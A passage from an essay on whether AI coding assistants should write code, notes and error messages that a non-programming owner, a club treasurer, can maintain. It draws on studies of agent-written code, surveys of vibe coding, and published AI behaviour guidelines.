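The note covers only faults that somebody foresaw. If the bank started listing amounts in cents, a member who had paid 30 euros would disappear from the practice list and everyone else would be sorted correctly, so the list would look normal. The treasurer would notice only if they remembered that member.

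### People who don't read notes or update them

An obvious objection is that people don't read documentation. In Shneiderman's experiment, students were told that the extra sheet would help, yet only a few used it until the experimenters reminded them. The students in Abdelsalam and colleagues' study mostly read the code first, and only 23% of their gaze went to comments. Letovsky and Soloway observed that maintainers are typically under pressure to get a change done.

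However, these readers could all read the code, so skipping the notes was often sensible. The treasurer can't read the code and has to rely on the notes. The kind of task also matters. Abdelsalam and colleagues describe a 2004 study in which experienced programmers who were correcting faults relied more on a program's documentation than those who were adding features. An owner whose script has just stopped working is also trying to correct a fault.

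An assistant can also put the note in the error message, where the owner will see it. Instead of stopping with `KeyError: 'Reference'`, the script could print that the bank's file has no column called Reference, followed by instructions for changing the name. A new treasurer would see this message too, whereas a separate page might get lost.

Keeping the note up to date is harder. A volunteer who fixes the script in a hurry probably won't correct the note, and Fluri's figure suggests that nobody will do it later. An agent can change the script and the note in one edit, but the treasurer has to trust that it did. If the agent moves the column names to a settings file and leaves the note alone, the treasurer will search `late_fees.py` for a word that is no longer there.

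The club could test the page once a year by asking someone who has never run the script to follow the instructions as far as the practice list. The handover to a new treasurer is a good time to do this. The test would cover the instructions for a renamed column only if somebody first changed a heading in a copy of the bank's file.

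## Whether an assistant can do the maintenance instead

The treasurer's page ends with an instruction to take any unforeseen problem to an assistant. If an assistant will repair the script whenever it breaks, the club could cut the page to that one instruction, because the treasurer would not need to know about column headings.

Some people who build coding agents already work this way. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 of them at 12 organisations between February and May 2026 and surveyed 80 more. One interviewee compared AI with compilers, which translate source code into machine code. Programmers distrusted compilers at first and checked their output, but most eventually stopped, and the interviewee expected the same to happen with AI. The same person said of old code, "I would just regenerate it with the newest libraries."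 Another, with more than 16 years in the industry, had not written a line of code in six months but had probably submitted over 100,000 lines.

The argument for leaving maintenance to an assistant needs four premises:

1. A capable assistant will be available and affordable when the program needs a change.
2. The assistant can work out what the program is for from whatever the earlier work left behind.
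3. The owner can say what they want and tell whether they got it.
4. The owner accepts the dependence.

### Whether a capable assistant will be there

An assistant can almost certainly make the repair for the renamed column. The error message contains the missing heading, which appears once in the script, so an assistant that also sees the top row of the bank's file only has to change one word. All of this fits in a short message to a free chat assistant. The price of a given level of ability has also been falling fast, so the repair will probably cost even less in ten months.

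Assistants also improve while the owner forgets how the script works, so the one asked to repair it will probably be better than the one that wrote it.

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that models are getting better at maintenance in particular. It tested 20 models on 100 long maintenance jobs from real Python projects. On average, a job covered 233 days of a project's history and 71 consecutive changes by its developers. In each round, one agent looked at which tests the current program failed and wrote up to five requirements, and a second agent implemented them. Each job ran for up to 20 rounds. The score gave more weight to later rounds, when the effects of poor early decisions would show. For all eight companies whose models were tested, the company's newer models always scored higher than its older ones, and the gains were larger among models released in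 2026.

The agents often caused regressions, which are changes that make a previously passing test fail. Most models avoided regressions throughout a job less than a quarter of the time, and only two, both from Anthropic's Claude Opus series, did so more than half the time.

These figures sound worse than they are for an owner who needs one change a year. If every job ran to 20 rounds and the rounds were independent, the chance of a clean round would be:

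```
25% of jobs clean:  0.25^(1/20) = 0.933
50% of jobs clean:  0.50^(1/20) = 0.966
```

So even a model that rarely finished a job cleanly might break nothing in 93% of its rounds, on programs far larger than the treasurer's. Stronger models have come out since. But a regression in the treasurer's script could send a payment reminder to someone who has already paid, while in these experiments it only made a test fail.

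An assistant can also change without the owner doing anything. Lyu and colleagues' interviewees said that a provider's update to a model could make their systems better or worse even when they had changed no code, prompts or tools. The treasurer is fairly safe from this, because the script is ordinary Python and runs the same way whichever model wrote it. If the club replaced the script with an agent that read the bank's file and emailed late payers each month, any model update could change who gets a reminder.

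### Whether agents can build on what agents left behind

An assistant that opens the script after ten months has the files but not the conversation in which the script was written. Two studies from 2026 tested how well agents work on code that agents wrote, and their results seem at first to conflict.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, built a test method called CodeThread. They started from existing benchmarks, in which an agent must resolve a real reported issue in a real program and pass the developers' tests. They then added an earlier step:

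- They deleted the bodies of certain functions, and an agent rewrote them from a detailed description.
- They kept only the rewrites that passed the program's existing tests and had not already solved the reported issue.
- An agent then tried to resolve the issue twice, once on the rewritten code and once on the original human code.

Patel and colleagues had agents attempt each issue twice, changing only who had written the earlier code. They tested four models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, on four benchmarks. In 12 of the 16 combinations, the agent resolved fewer issues on agent-written code. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, where its success rate fell from about 45% to 32%. Across the 406 issues that all four models had in common, the average drop was about 5.5 points.

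In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents make sequences of three real changes to the same program. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 such sequences from 50 Python projects. Each agent made the second and third changes twice, starting once from the developers' code and once from its own earlier code. Each change had tests that the agents never saw, and the developers' code passed all the tests at every step.

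Across 1,996 paired attempts, agents solved 5.6 points fewer new tasks on their own earlier code. When the tests from earlier changes also had to pass, the gap was 14.0 points, with 19.6% success against 33.6%. Pan and colleagues then separated the attempts by whether the inherited code was already failing earlier tests:

| Agent's own earlier code | Attempts | Success from developers' code | Success from its own code |
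|---|---|---|---|
| Failed earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passed earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

Part of the gap in the first row follows from the definition of success, because a failure that the agent inherited and didn't repair counts against it. But agents were also 7.6 points less likely to solve the new task when it was scored separately. In the second row, agents did as well on their own code as on the developers'. Pan and colleagues conclude that the gap comes from earlier failures that nobody repaired, and that agent-written code is no harder to build on than developers' code.

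Patel and colleagues had excluded such failures in advance, since every rewrite had to pass the existing tests, and they still found a drop. There are several ways both results could be right:

- Code can pass its tests and still behave differently on inputs that the tests don't cover. In Patel and colleagues' data, the clearest sign of trouble in the agent's code was a change to how it checked inputs or handled errors. Among issues that an agent resolved on only one of the two versions, such a change multiplied the odds that it was the human version by 1.83. Standard measures of complexity and length in the rewritten code predicted nothing.
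- In CodeThread, the second task depended on the functions that the agent had rewritten. In SWE-Maintain, 55 of the 200 later changes had nothing to do with the earlier ones, so awkward code had fewer chances to matter. This can't be the whole explanation, because Pan and colleagues found that agents tended to do better when their earlier work had touched the functions that the next task needed.
- The SWE-Maintain changes were small, with a median of 17 lines in one file. Patel and colleagues found their largest drop on the benchmark with the longest edits.
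- The 647 attempts with no inherited failures were the easier ones, as the agents' much higher success rate from the developers' code shows. An agent that managed the earlier change may have been working on a program it could handle.

The first explanation seems the most important, and one of Pan and colleagues' cases supports it. A developer updated a small task-scheduling program for a new version of Python by defining two missing names once, for the whole file. An agent given the same job edited only the places its task mentioned. Both versions passed the tests for that change and the next one. Then the project gained more code that used the missing names, and the agent's version crashed on a task unrelated to those names.

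The treasurer's script could go wrong in the same way. Patel and colleagues count a silent fallback as altered input handling, and their example uses the same kind of `get` as the tempting repair to line 4. After that repair, the next assistant would find a script that runs without an error message. But when Patel and colleagues had a model examine 262 failures on agent-written code that behaved differently from the original, it traced only about a fifth of them to that difference. Most of the rest remain unexplained.

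In both studies, the agent was told what the new change should achieve, so neither tested whether an agent can find out why a program does what it does. Code shows what an earlier assistant did, which may not be what the owner asked for. In another of Pan and colleagues' cases, an agent had split a text into lines and lost the line endings. When asked for a related feature, it read and reused its own faulty logic and failed again. Suppose the committee had wanted 30 euros to count as a full fee for students and the first assistant had missed that. A second assistant, asked to allow payment in two halves, would find 60 on line 3 and build on it.

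Professionals have the same difficulty. One person Lyu and colleagues interviewed has to ask coworkers why they wrote code a certain way, "but the model has no way to ask." Some teams now configure their agents to stop and ask a person when the agents lack this knowledge, and 83.5% of the survey's respondents rated this effective. The treasurer's assistant could ask too, but someone at the club would have to know the answer or have written it down.

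### Whether the owner can ask for the right thing and recognise it

The treasurer can ask for a repair by pasting the error message. Asking for a change takes more thought, because a request like "Let members pay in two halves" leaves open whether someone who has paid 20 euros of the first 30 gets a reminder, and when the second half is due. A good assistant will ask, and the treasurer knows the club well enough to answer better than a programmer could, but checking the result is harder.

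The best evidence on people like the treasurer comes from a survey of vibe coding, the practice of building software by prompting an AI and judging the result mostly by running it. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, questioned 162 people who do this, 54 each with no programming background, some training, or professional experience. The table gives the median agreement with five statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

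| Statement | No background | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| It lets me build software I could not have built otherwise | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| The code is often fragile or error-prone | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| I trust the AI's code even when I don't fully understand it | 3.5 | 3 | 3 |
| If an error occurs, I prompt again instead of debugging by hand | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| I sometimes give up on debugging because I can't understand the AI's code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

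The groups differed significantly on the first statement and the last two, but not on the second and third. People without a programming background were about as wary of the code as professionals were, but less able to act on that wariness. About 45% of the professionals said they always checked generated code before using it. The only people who said they never did were in the group with no programming background.

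Someone who gives up on debugging may still get a working version by prompting again, and Fawzy and colleagues acknowledge that this can be an efficient way to work. They didn't measure whether anybody's repairs succeeded. Most participants used ordinary chat assistants in February 2026, with ChatGPT by far the most common. A current coding agent would run the program itself and fix many of the errors before the owner saw them.

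The differences between the groups disappeared when Fawzy and colleagues adjusted for how long people had used these tools and how much they coded without them. People who coded more on their own re-prompted less often and checked the code more. A treasurer who only runs a finished script every month doesn't get that coding practice.

*Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025), an earlier review by the same researchers, covers 101 blog posts, articles and similar sources containing 518 accounts of vibe coding. It describes a new group of vulnerable developers who can build a product but can't debug it. People who write about their projects online aren't typical, so the review doesn't show how common this is. It also cites a study by Feldman and Anderson of people with no programming training, who could produce basic programs with an assistant but had trouble saying what they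 wanted and checking that the code did it.

Professional developers who have agents write their code keep control in other ways. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) reports observations of 13 experienced developers working with agents. Nine, all working in their own field, reviewed every change. Three with unfamiliar tasks let the agent lead and did not necessarily read its code, but they monitored its decisions and the program's behaviour. For example, they refused to let it install some extra software, or used a debugger to trace a fault.

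So a person can judge a program without reading all of it. These three relied on general engineering experience, but the treasurer can use what they know about the members instead. They could pick three people who have certainly paid and three who certainly haven't, and look for them on the practice list. Like the warning on their page, this would catch a repair that broke everything but probably miss a mistake affecting one unusual payment.

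Lyu and colleagues' interviews describe teams that handed repairs back to AI because nobody understood the code. One developer asks an assistant to find and fix the fault, then runs regression tests, which check that everything that used to work still does. The survey figure for this practice, "53.9% effective", is a rating, not the share of repairs that succeeded. The 80 respondents scored each of 12 practices from "very ineffective" to "essential", and 53.9% appears to be the share who considered this one effective. That was the lowest rating of the 12.

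The respondents had doubts even though they had all built such agents and might be expected to think well of them. The survey didn't ask about repairs to small scripts, so their doubts may apply to the whole practice or only to large programs that many people work on. But the developer's method depends on tests that somebody trusts, and the treasurer has only the practice list and the memory of what the committee decided.

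### Whether the owner accepts the dependence

Relying on an assistant is not obviously worse than the alternatives. Without one, the treasurer would depend on a friend who can program, or on a paid developer who might not want a job this small. The club already depends on its bank and its email provider. The club also does not have to keep using the assistant that wrote the script, since any other assistant can read eight lines of Python.

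Many owners have in effect accepted this already. In Fawzy and colleagues' survey, 46% of the people with no programming background said they never coded without AI. Lyu and colleagues point out that each repair people hand back to an assistant without understanding it makes them more dependent on the assistant. That dependence matters for a team that may have to explain its system to an auditor or a customer. For the treasurer it matters mainly if an assistant fails at a bad moment, and even then late-fee reminders can wait a week, whereas a shop would need its online checkout repaired much sooner.

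Relying on an assistant to maintain code is riskier than relying on a compiler. Programmers who stopped reading machine code still read and kept their source code, and a compiler translates it according to fixed rules. The treasurer's closest equivalent to source code is the request they typed in January. It was in ordinary language that left much for the assistant to decide, and the conversation may no longer exist.

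Lyu and colleagues call the more careful version of the idea regenerative software. The owner keeps the specifications, tests and constraints, and an assistant writes new code from them when needed. Of the survey's respondents, 67.1% rated the approach effective. It would suit the treasurer, because the club could throw away the script each time it broke, as long as it kept a description of the rules, a sample of the bank's file and a list of who should get a reminder given that sample. The treasurer would never have to understand the code, but would have to keep the description of the rules correct.

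### What is left for the owner to understand

| The owner's job | What an assistant can take over | What the treasurer still has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Operate | Starting the script and fetching the file, if the club lets an agent do it | That real emails go out, and when not to send them |
| Judge the output | Looking up whether a payment is in the bank's file | What the committee decided, and facts in no file, such as a fee paid in cash |
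| Change | All the coding | What the club wants in awkward cases |
| Repair | Finding the fault and fixing the code | That something is wrong, and whether the repaired script picks the right members |

An owner who delegates maintenance to an assistant doesn't need to understand the code itself. The assistant can read the file and find every fact the treasurer lacked for handling the renamed column and the fee in two halves. Delegation therefore reduces the comprehension debt even though the treasurer learns nothing.

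But judging the results becomes more important, because a treasurer who accepts a repaired file from an assistant knows only that the error has gone, whereas following repair instructions would have shown them that one word changed. They have to check the results to see whether the script still does what the club wants.

The treasurer also has to notice that there is a problem. If the bank started listing amounts in cents, the script would keep running without an error but get the wrong answer, and an assistant that waits for a request would not detect it. An agent that checked the results every month could catch some such faults, perhaps most. It would need criteria for a correct result, and the treasurer would have to supply those that only the club can decide.

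The case for delegating the code to an assistant is stronger for a 600-line program, because no volunteer is going to learn it. But the result is also harder to judge, since a bigger program makes more decisions and a single practice list shows a smaller share of them.

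## Whether assistants should write for the owner by default

Even if an assistant does all the coding, the treasurer has to know that the script sends real emails, what the committee decided and which members belong on the list. The assistant that writes the script in January could record those facts where the treasurer will find them in November. Or it could hand over only the eight working lines, since the treasurer asked just for a script that emails late payers.

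Writing for the owner means writing a program that its owner can operate, judge, change and repair without remembering the conversation, using whatever help they are likely to have. The treasurer needs a practice mode, half a page of notes and error messages in plain English, while conventional code may be enough for a professional.

The argument for writing for the owner by default starts from the premise that helping people means serving the purpose behind their request. Someone who asks for a program usually wants to use it later, which takes some understanding of it. The assistant can often tell who will need that understanding, so it should write for that person unless told otherwise.

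### A script without a lesson

Companies that build assistants already accept that helping goes beyond the literal request. Anthropic publishes a long description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, and uses it in training them. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude’s Constitution*, list several things Claude should attend to:

- Immediate desires, the outcome somebody is asking for, which Claude should read neither too literally nor too liberally.
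- Final goals, the objectives behind the request. Someone who wants one bug fixed probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, though not necessarily fix them.
- Background desiderata, the standards a person might not mention even if asked, such as staying in the programming language they already use.

Writing only the eight lines would take the treasurer's request too literally, while building a membership database or teaching a course in Python would take it too liberally. The treasurer's final goal is presumably for the club to collect its fees every year without much work. The script should also never email the whole club by mistake, a standard the treasurer wouldn't think to mention.

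One objection to writing for the owner by default is that it is paternalistic. The treasurer volunteered to look after the club's money and may want only a working script. Most of the students who preferred a coding agent did so knowing that they understood less of their code.

Askell and Carlsmith partly agree with this objection. They accept reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, and their example is someone who asks for code and doesn't want to learn how to write it. They make exceptions for people who have said they want to improve, and for cases where Claude can reasonably infer that the dependence isn't in the person's interest.

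People can endorse one kind of reliance and regret another. In *Using AI Without Losing Your Humanity*, Breunig (2026) describes losing good handwriting to the keyboard and some knowledge of streets to map apps, and minds only the second loss, and that one slightly. The treasurer would almost certainly endorse never learning Python. They are much less likely to endorse not having the one sentence about the bank's column heading, though its absence causes no trouble until they need it.

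The objection that this is paternalistic applies to lessons but not to notes. An assistant would be paternalistic if it held back the finished script until the treasurer could explain it, but the treasurer can ignore a page of notes in the club's folder.

OpenAI makes a similar distinction in the October 2026 revision of its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences, and raise these when appropriate. It should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision the user has already made.

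For example, the assistant might judge that a spreadsheet would suit the treasurer better than a Python script. The treasurer already knows how to use spreadsheets, and a formula could mark the late payers, though they would have to write the emails themselves. The assistant can suggest this in a sentence, but if it built the spreadsheet instead of the script, it would be making the treasurer's decision.

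### Programs that nobody runs twice

People run many programs once and delete them, so we can't assume that a program written for a purpose will be used later. Explaining every program would waste time and money.

The money is trivial for a small program. The treasurer's page has about 160 words, or roughly 250 tokens, the pieces of text by which companies charge for their models. Even at 50 dollars per million tokens, it would cost just over a cent. Reading takes longer. Suppose the treasurer spends two minutes on the page on the first day, and that having it saves 40 minutes when something breaks. Then it is worth reading if

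```
chance of needing it × 40 minutes > 2 minutes
```

which is true whenever the chance is above 5%. A script that runs every month on another organisation's file easily passes. If the page saved only ten minutes, the chance would have to be above 20%, which the treasurer's script probably still passes. And if the treasurer files the page unread until the script breaks, it costs them almost nothing.

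A professional might send an assistant 30 requests a day. If each reply included an extra minute of unwanted explanation, reading the explanations would take half an hour of every working day. That is a good reason to keep replies short, but a poor reason to leave out a note about a program that will stay in use.

### What plain code costs

Owners need some understanding of a program to use it later, but if an assistant does the repairs, they mostly need to understand how the program behaves. That weakens the case for plain code, which can also be slower, longer or easier to break.

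Writing for the owner can make code slower, but the difference is usually too small to matter to owners like the treasurer. Line 1 of the script makes `paid` a set, which Python can search almost instantly. A beginner is more likely to know lists, which Python searches one item at a time from the start. With 200 members and 300 payments, the list version needs at most 60,000 comparisons, and nobody would notice the delay. A national federation with 100,000 members and 100,000 payments could need 10 billion comparisons, which would take five and a half minutes at 30 million a second.

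The conflict with robustness is more serious. In Python, the check that stops the script when no payment matches a member could look like this:

```
if not any(m["number"] in paid for m in members):
    sys.exit("No payment matches any member. No emails sent.")
```

These two lines guard against the `row.get` repair, but the first puts a loop inside a condition, and the treasurer would understand little of it. Leaving out the check would make the code easier to read, but the program would be worse for its owner.

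For an owner who never reads code, the assistant should choose the robust version and put its effort into the message in quotation marks, which is the part the treasurer will see. Values the owner may have to edit, such as the fee and the bank's column headings, should still sit at the top of the file under plain names. An owner who knows a little Python and plans to make small changes will find the plain loop more useful, and may accept some extra lines to have it.

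### Guessing who the owner is

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) points out that a model has only what it can observe in the current interaction. It rarely knows the user's full situation or what will happen to its output afterwards. If the treasurer types only "write a Python script that emails members who haven't paid", the model can't tell who is asking.

Most conversations contain more clues than that. Someone who asks where to paste the code probably doesn't program. A coding agent can see whether it is working in a folder with one file or in a shared repository with tests and written style rules. Some assistants also remember earlier chats. OpenAI's October revision adds a subsection on using conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want. Mowshowitz summarises it as saying that the model should adjust to such evidence without overgeneralising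 from it or overriding the details of the request.

An assistant may correctly guess what the person asking wants and still be wrong about what the owner needs. When a developer asks for a change to a shared repository, the owners include every colleague who will work on that code, and they have agreed on conventions. An assistant that followed the developer's personal taste instead would annoy those colleagues. This is a good objection to writing for the person asking, but not to writing for the owner, which requires following the team's conventions.

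The treasurer's club could have the opposite problem. Suppose the treasurer is a software engineer, and the assistant remembers months of expert questions about Python. A compact script with no notes would suit this treasurer, but the person the club elects in the spring might not be able to maintain it. Askell and Carlsmith distinguish the people whose instructions Claude should act on from third parties whose interests it should still take into account. The next treasurer is one of these third parties, as are the members who might get a wrong reminder.

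Mistaking an expert for a novice does harm too. Someone who has written Python for ten years doesn't want a comment explaining what `float` does and would have to delete it. They may also get a long loop where they expected one line. Mistaking a novice for an expert is probably worse in a single case, because the novice can't fill in what was left out. But programmers send assistants a lot of requests, so an assistant that assumed everyone was a beginner would be wrong very often.

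An assistant can reduce the harm from both mistakes by writing down only what no reader could find in the code. "This word must match the heading in the bank's file" doesn't insult an expert, because even someone who knows Python well wouldn't know that about the club's bank. The same is true of a note recording the committee's decision on part payments. The assistant can explain how a loop works in the conversation if somebody asks.

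### What comes as standard

An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) uses code as an example to explain why defaults are necessary. When a user asks for code without further guidance, the model has to decide whether to explain it in detail or just deliver something that runs. OpenAI preferred to settle such questions with guidelines, the weakest kind of instruction in the document. Users can override a guideline implicitly, for instance through the context of their request.

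The October 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec drops most of the detailed guidance on style and organises the rest around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes considering the circumstances of the people affected, following professional norms and doing work that people can rely on.

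OpenAI defines these values for everything its models do, so what they imply for code is a matter of interpretation:

- Agency supports the repair instructions on the treasurer's page, which let them act on a renamed column without asking anybody. It also supports telling them that the script counts 30 euros as unpaid, so that the club can choose.
- Care supports the practice mode, because members who get a wrong reminder are among those affected. In a shared repository, it supports following the team's conventions.

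A stronger reading of "understand" would be a reason to teach the treasurer some Python, but the same definition includes choosing, and a treasurer who has chosen not to learn is exercising agency. Mowshowitz complains that many of the revision's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach what to do in difficult cases, and the treasurer's is arguably one. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change. OpenAI also admits that its models do not yet fully follow the document, so it is better evidence of the company's intentions than of how the models behave.

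Product settings show more directly what people get without asking. Claude Code has "output styles", sets of instructions that apply to every response in a session. The documentation that Anthropic publishes describes five built-in ones:

| Style | What Claude does | On from the start? |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Follows standard instructions for software engineering | yes |
| Proactive | Starts at once and makes routine decisions without asking, but checks before deleting data or changing a shared system | no |
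| Concise | Opens with the answer and skips the narration, but gives errors and security warnings in full | no |
| Explanatory | Adds short blocks labelled "Insight" on why it made its choices | no |
| Learning | Adds the same blocks, and leaves a few lines with a real design decision for the user to write | no |

In the Explanatory style, Claude puts the Insight blocks in the conversation rather than in file comments. This suits a developer who reads along, and it keeps a shared repository free of clutter. But after ten months, when the conversation is gone, the treasurer would have the same eight lines as before. The Learning style would ask the treasurer to write code they can't write.

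Other assistants have comparable features. ChatGPT lets users store custom instructions, which they have to write themselves. In July 2025 OpenAI added a study mode that guides students with questions, but students had to switch it on.

Claude Code's users can also write a style of their own. But Anthropic recommends styles for how Claude responds, and the CLAUDE.md file for what Claude should know. The club could therefore put something like this in CLAUDE.md:

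```
The owner of this program is a club treasurer who cannot code.
The treasurer changes every year or two.
Describe every change by its effect on members and emails.
Keep the owner's page correct after every change.
```

Few treasurers will know that such a file exists, or that they could ask for the practice mode and the page of notes, because someone who has never maintained a program doesn't know what they will need later. This is the best reason for a default. An expert can tell the assistant to leave out an unwanted note next time, but a novice who never gets one may not notice for ten months. The assistant could also write the four lines itself once it knows who the owner is.

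### Four requests

Suppose the treasurer wants a script to rename 300 photos from the summer tournament by date, and will run it only once. The assistant should deliver a short script and one sentence on what it will change, without notes or an explanation of the code. The script should still protect the photos, for example by renaming copies, because a mistake could be permanent. If the treasurer mentions that there is a tournament every summer, the assistant should add a few lines on how to run the script again.

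The late-fee script needs far more. The assistant should write the practice mode, the check that some payments match, error messages that explain how to fix the problem, and the half-page of notes. It should explain the code itself only briefly. Before writing, it should ask whether part payments count, because that is the club's decision and the answer changes who gets an email.

A professional making a small change to a program that a team maintains needs none of this. The assistant should match the repository's names, structure and density of comments, even where plainer code is possible. It should put the reason for the change wherever the team records reasons, usually in the patch description. If the professional is new to Python, the explanation belongs in the conversation rather than the code, and the Explanatory style fits well.

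Suppose a student pastes in an assignment sheet that asks for a function returning the members who haven't paid. The student will submit the code and never open it again, so concern for later use would justify only a correct answer. But the purpose of the assignment is learning, so the exception that Askell and Carlsmith make for people who want to improve may apply. The assistant can't tell from the sheet whether this student wants to improve, since they could be finishing a compulsory course in a subject they will never use.

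The assistant should start with an explanation or a hint and leave the central lines to the student, much as in the Learning style. It should tell the student it is doing this, and give the full solution if the student then asks for it. Some teachers will find this too lenient. A university that supplies the assistant can set a stricter rule, because Askell and Carlsmith allow "operators", the organisations that build products on Claude, to restrict what it does for their users. Without such an instruction, the assistant would have to guess the rules of the course.

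### Asking, inferring or one plain default

An assistant could reach these recommendations by asking who the owner is or inferring it from context. It could also skip this step and give everybody plain, commented code with a page of notes.

| Request | Ask | Infer from context | One plain default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo script | The question is a nuisance | Works if the request shows that it is a one-off | Produces a page nobody needs |
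| Late-fee script | Works | Works if the treasurer mentions the club or their inexperience | Works |
| Team patch | The repository already answers the question | Works | Clashes with the team's conventions |
| Assignment | Works if the student answers honestly | Usually works, since the sheet is recognisable | Hands over a complete, well-explained solution |

The plain default works well only for the treasurer, whose needs it puts ahead of those of professionals and students. Its advantage is that people know what they will get, and OpenAI gives predictability as a main reason for having defaults.

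Inference handles the most cases without bothering anyone, and fails when the request contains no clues. Asking is worthwhile when

```
chance of a wrong guess × cost of a wrong guess > cost of the question
```

Suppose the question takes half a minute. If a wrong guess would take the treasurer an hour to sort out in November, the assistant should ask whenever the chance of guessing wrong is above 0.8%. If a professional would have to spend two minutes deleting comments, the assistant should ask only if the chance is above 25%, and the repository's files usually make the chance far smaller.

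The best policy is therefore for the assistant to infer who will maintain the program and whether they can code, and to ask if it has too few clues and the program looks likely to stay in use. A good question is "If this stops working next year, who will deal with it, and can they program?" This is about the owner, whereas "What is your level of expertise?" covers only the person typing and can lead to insulting misjudgments. The assistant can record the answer in the project's files so that it has to ask only once.

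If nobody answers, the assistant should write conventional code that behaves safely and add the few facts that no reader could find in the code. This adds less than the plain default, and a professional would have little reason to object to it. The treasurer would get less than they need, but they would still get the sentence about the bank's heading.

An agent that works overnight can't ask who will read its notes, so it can state its assumption at the top, such as "Written for someone who does not program". A developer who inherits the script will then know why the notes are there and can delete them.

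## How to measure whether an owner can maintain the code

The advice to give the treasurer a practice mode and half a page of notes is a prediction about what will help in November. It is hard to test, partly because researchers have no agreed way to measure program comprehension. According to Marvin Wyrich's *Source Code Comprehension* (2023), the field has never defined comprehension, so in each experiment it means whatever the tasks measure. The few studies that compared common measures mostly found no correlation between them.

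The choice of measure can decide the result. Balepur and colleagues found a large gap between their two groups when they asked students to recognise their own code, but none when they asked what a change would do. If they had asked only one kind of question, they could have reported either finding. Bartl, Wyrich and colleagues (2026), in *A Facet-Based Perspective on Code Comprehension Task Design*, observe that researchers often pick tasks because earlier studies used them or because they are practical, and rarely state which mental demands the tasks should make.

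*Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) sorts tasks by level. The lowest is reading the text, followed by parsing the syntax, interpreting single instructions and explaining what the whole program does. In a "black-box" task, people only have to use the code, with the help of its documentation. The treasurer might do well on such a task and fail nearly everything else. A test of single instructions would suggest that they can't maintain the code, even if they could fix the renamed column in five minutes from their notes.

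### Six instruments

| Instrument | What it captures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | Confidence, which affects whether an owner opens the file at all | People may not know how much they have forgotten |
| Recall questions | Memory of names and snippets | An owner can look these up |
| Purpose and "what if" questions | A picture of how the program behaves | A programmer can work out the answer from code in the question |
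| Planted errors | Whether a person notices that something is wrong | Memory does much of the work, and someone who marks everything misses nothing |
| Extension task | Whether a person can make a change | The result also depends on the starting code and the difficulty of the task |
| Time to a correct change | What maintenance costs the owner | It leaves out people who never get there |

Studies in this field often use comprehension questions and error-finding tasks, but they rarely test people on their own code. Oertel and colleagues checked a review of 95 experiments published between 1979 and 2019, and none of those experiments did. Experimenters usually prepare the snippets in advance, so that everybody reads the same code, and vary one property, such as the names. They could also assume that people understood the programs they had written, which is a poor assumption when an assistant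 wrote the owner's code.

Testing people on their own code takes extra work because every participant has a different program. Oertel and colleagues solved this with rules for planting errors in almost any solution. Balepur and colleagues used a model to write the questions, so they had to check that wrong answers didn't stand out by their style. They gave 12 of the questions to two students who had never seen the code, and the students got 38% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

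Self-ratings are the easiest measure to collect, and they are somewhat informative. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, a rating one step higher on a five-point scale was associated with about 20% less time per planted error. But 24 of the 33 raters gave their own code the top rating, and 18 rated their own code and the assisted code the same. In Balepur and colleagues' study, ratings explained about a third of the variation in quiz scores and a fifth of the variation in extension scores.

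What people hear about code beforehand may also affect their ratings. A treasurer might well rate the script as clearer if the assistant had just called it simple. *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions* (2022), which reports an experiment on this question with 256 participants, argues that if advance information does shift ratings, researchers should use ratings only when they can control what every participant has heard.

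Questions about behaviour suit the treasurer better if they leave out the code. For example, you could ask what happens if a member pays 30 euros twice. The script compares each payment separately with 60 euros, so that member gets a reminder. An owner who knows this can answer the member's complaint without knowing what a loop is.

The experimenter could adapt planted errors in the same way, by putting three wrong names on the practice list and seeing whether the treasurer notices. The score has to count false alarms too. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, 17 of the 134 places that people marked in unseen code contained no error, compared with 3 of 127 in their own code. The researchers also varied the number of planted errors, so that nobody could stop searching at an expected number. They say they can't be sure that finding errors measures comprehension, because people found so many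 of the errors from memory.

Extension tasks come closest to maintenance, but their difficulty is hard to control. In *Too Simple?*, Rein, Beckmann and colleagues (2023) examined the maintenance tasks that researchers use to evaluate programming tools and concluded that task complexity may always be too complicated to control fully. An owner's performance on one extension task therefore can't show how well they would manage the next.

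Benchmarks in which agents maintain code on their own measure whether an assistant can make a change, but not whether the code's owner would ask for the right change or notice a wrong one.

### A test with a delay

A better test would reproduce the treasurer's situation, including the months in between. It could go like this:

1. Recruit people who have a suitable chore and can't program, such as club treasurers or teachers. Give them a short quiz on code and computers to record where they start.
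2. Have each person obtain a program for the same job from an assistant. Chance decides whether the assistant works as usual or writes for the owner. Every program must pass the same hidden tests before the person leaves, because otherwise later differences could come from a bad start.
3. Tell participants that the study is about how people use such programs, and explain the full purpose at the end. Oertel and colleagues did something similar, to stop people from studying the code unusually hard.
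4. For eight weeks, send participants a new bank file every fortnight. They run the program, and all its emails go to a test mailbox.
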